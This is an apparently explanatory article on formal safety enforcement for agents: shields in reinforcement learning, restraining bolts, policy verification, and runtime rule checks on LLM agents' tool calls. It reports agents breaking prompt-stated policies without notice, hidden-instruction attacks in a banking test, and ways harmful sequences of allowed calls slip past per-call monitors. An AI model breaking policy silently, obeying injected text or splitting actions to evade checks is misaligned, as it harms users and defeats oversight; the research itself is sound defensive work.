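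1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, here $\Box \neg \text{broken}$ ("the vase is never broken"). A program converts it into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine in which some states are safe. This one has two states, "intact" and "broken", and only "intact" is safe.
2. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment, which states what could happen after each action. Here it contains the map and the slope.
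3. A program treats the two as a game between the agent and the environment, in which the environment may do anything the model allows. It finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.
4. The shield blocks every action that could take the agent out of this region.

To find the winning region, the program starts with all the safe states, $W_0$, and repeatedly removes those from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

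$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } T(s, a) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

Here $T(s, a)$ is the set of states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. On the grid, $W_0$ contains every square except B4. The first round removes B3, because the robot may roll from there into the vase. The second round removes B2, because the robot may roll from there to B3. Later rounds remove no more squares, so the winning region is B1 and the whole top row.

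The shield therefore blocks moving right from B1 and moving down from A2, A3 or A4. A program that checked only whether the next square held a vase would have let the robot onto the slope. The learner can choose any other move. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only when this is necessary under the model.

The model lists what could happen but not how likely it is, so the shield keeps the robot off the slope even if it would roll only once in a thousand steps. Later work, such as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), deals with probabilistic safety instead.

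A designer can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the second arrangement, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Results and the assumption behind them

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and a simulated water tank. The driving agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the one with a shield never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield kept the agent from breaking two rules about when the submarine may surface, without changing the score.

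Shields often sped up learning as well. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but those with a shield found it much sooner. In the grid worlds, part of the gain came from letting the agent rank several actions, because it could then learn about the action it took and each unsafe action the shield rejected.

The tank also shows why the shield must look ahead. It holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

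The guarantee depends on the model covering everything that can happen in the environment. If A3 also sloped towards B3 and the designer had missed this, the shield would let the robot walk onto A3, and the robot could roll from there to the vase. The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

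### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposes a weaker kind of control for designers who have no model or cannot block the agent's actions. The restraining bolt, named after a device that restricts droids in Star Wars, works like a reward machine compiled from a temporal-logic rule and adds its rewards to the agent's own.

The main difference is that the bolt has its own sensors. In one simulated example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party but can't tell the guests apart. The bolt can identify each guest and their age, and it records what they have received. Its rule is that the robot must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. With two guests, the robot learned to follow this rule after about a minute of simulation.

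The same restraining bolt can work with different agents. In the game Breakout, a rule to clear the columns of bricks from left to right worked both for an agent that could only move its paddle and for one that could also fire at the bricks.

De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will obey the rule during training or afterwards. The rule may be impossible for that agent to follow, or the extra reward for following it may be too small compared with the reward for breaking it. The coffee robot could still walk over a decoration if the shortcut were worth more than the extra reward.

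### Proving that a policy is safe

A shield supervises an agent as it acts. A designer can also try to prove, before using a policy, that it obeys a rule. This is easier for a decision tree than for a large neural network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural policy. VIPER gives each situation a weight based on how much reward the worst action there would lose:

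$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

VIPER trains a decision tree, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would lose more reward. On Atari Pong, it needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without this weighting needed 7,967.

They proved a stronger property for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, it will keep returning, and the player never loses. A solver looked for a starting position in the upper half from which the ball would not return in time.

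The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it, even though the tree had played perfectly in testing. The neural policy didn't make this mistake, so the imitation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found two separate repairs, adding a branch to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved that the player never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

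These proofs, too, need a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had no model of the real Atari game, so they couldn't prove that their tree never loses at it. Their proof that a cart keeps its pole balanced covers only the first ten steps and uses simplified physics.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

Nobody has a complete model of everything that a language-model agent might encounter. Developers can still check each action just before the agent carries it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such checks. The coffee rule might look like this:

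```
rule @protect_decorations
trigger
    move
check
    leads_onto_decoration
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that starts the check. The condition `leads_onto_decoration` is a Python function written by a developer or a language model. A rule can stop the agent, but it can also require the user's permission, run another action or prompt the model to reconsider.

On a benchmark of household tasks, an agent without these rules carried out 79% of the instructions that would break or drop something. With the rules, it carried out none of those instructions and none of the hazardous ones in the nine other categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the agent might do worse with hazards they hadn't been told about.

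A second test gave a coding agent risky instructions. The researchers inspected the 333 programs that the rules flagged and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. The checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task on average.

OpenAI's o1 model could also write the rules, but some were too broad or too narrow. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rules for protecting system files sometimes covered only the files in its examples.

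### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

Developers often just state the rules in the model's prompt, but the model can break them without anyone noticing. In a simulated airline helpdesk, the cancellation tool may check only that a booking exists before cancelling it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures in this setting left the booking records wrong without producing an error message.

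Four short programs, called gates, were added to check proposed changes against the booking records. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also attempted forbidden changes. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, though this test was run only once.

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the gate for cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. Reddy and colleagues also found that gates added little in a shop simulation whose tools already enforced the policy.

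People wrote those gates by hand. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn the written policy into rules, which ordinary code then enforced. The table shows how many of the agents' state-changing calls, such as cancelling a booking, broke the policy:

| Agent and setting | Policy in the prompt only | With enforced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
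| Gemma 4 26B, shop | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | 86.9% (359 of 413) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |

The first figure falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy's requirement for customer confirmation. The airline agents also made far fewer changes with the rules in place, but they completed more tasks. Yu and colleagues were testing their own company's system.

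Enforcing the model's first drafts would have caused serious problems. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two needed to log in. A program that compared the rules with the list of tools repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts for faults of this kind. Some faults appear only in use. During development, one rule refused 95.9% of the calls it checked in runs where the agent had succeeded.

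Enforcing the rules in code also takes only microseconds per decision. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival system that uses a language model to check each change, the simulations took 74% longer on average.

In a banking test, attackers hid instructions in text that the agent would read, such as a bill. Without enforced rules, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. A rule that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before reduced this to zero. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the rule, compared with 79.2% without it.

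False alarms can be more common than this. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Harms that the rules miss

In 8 of the 288 banking attacks, the agent sent the payment the attacker requested to someone the user had paid before. The policy allowed the payment, even though the user lost money to the wrong person. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a program can apply its rules consistently even when the rules are incomplete. Likewise, the coffee robot could protect every decoration and still pour the coffee over a laptop if no rule forbade it.

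A rule also fails if the system doesn't recognise the situation the rule covers. Suppose the robot's camera misses a decoration 2% of the time, and the robot steps on any decoration it doesn't detect. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breakage in 100 encounters is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

Steps that are each allowed can also add up to harm. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that hidden instructions can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of ordinary tool calls. For example, if a shop's agent may refund up to $100 without approval, ten $90 refunds to the same customer would pass a separate check on each call, although they total $900.

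A rule can take earlier steps into account, as the one for the water valve does. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks an agent's accumulated permissions and costs across a conversation. But the designer still has to decide which total to limit. A limit of $100 per customer would stop the repeated refunds, but not an agent that sends $90 to each of ten accounts belonging to the same person.
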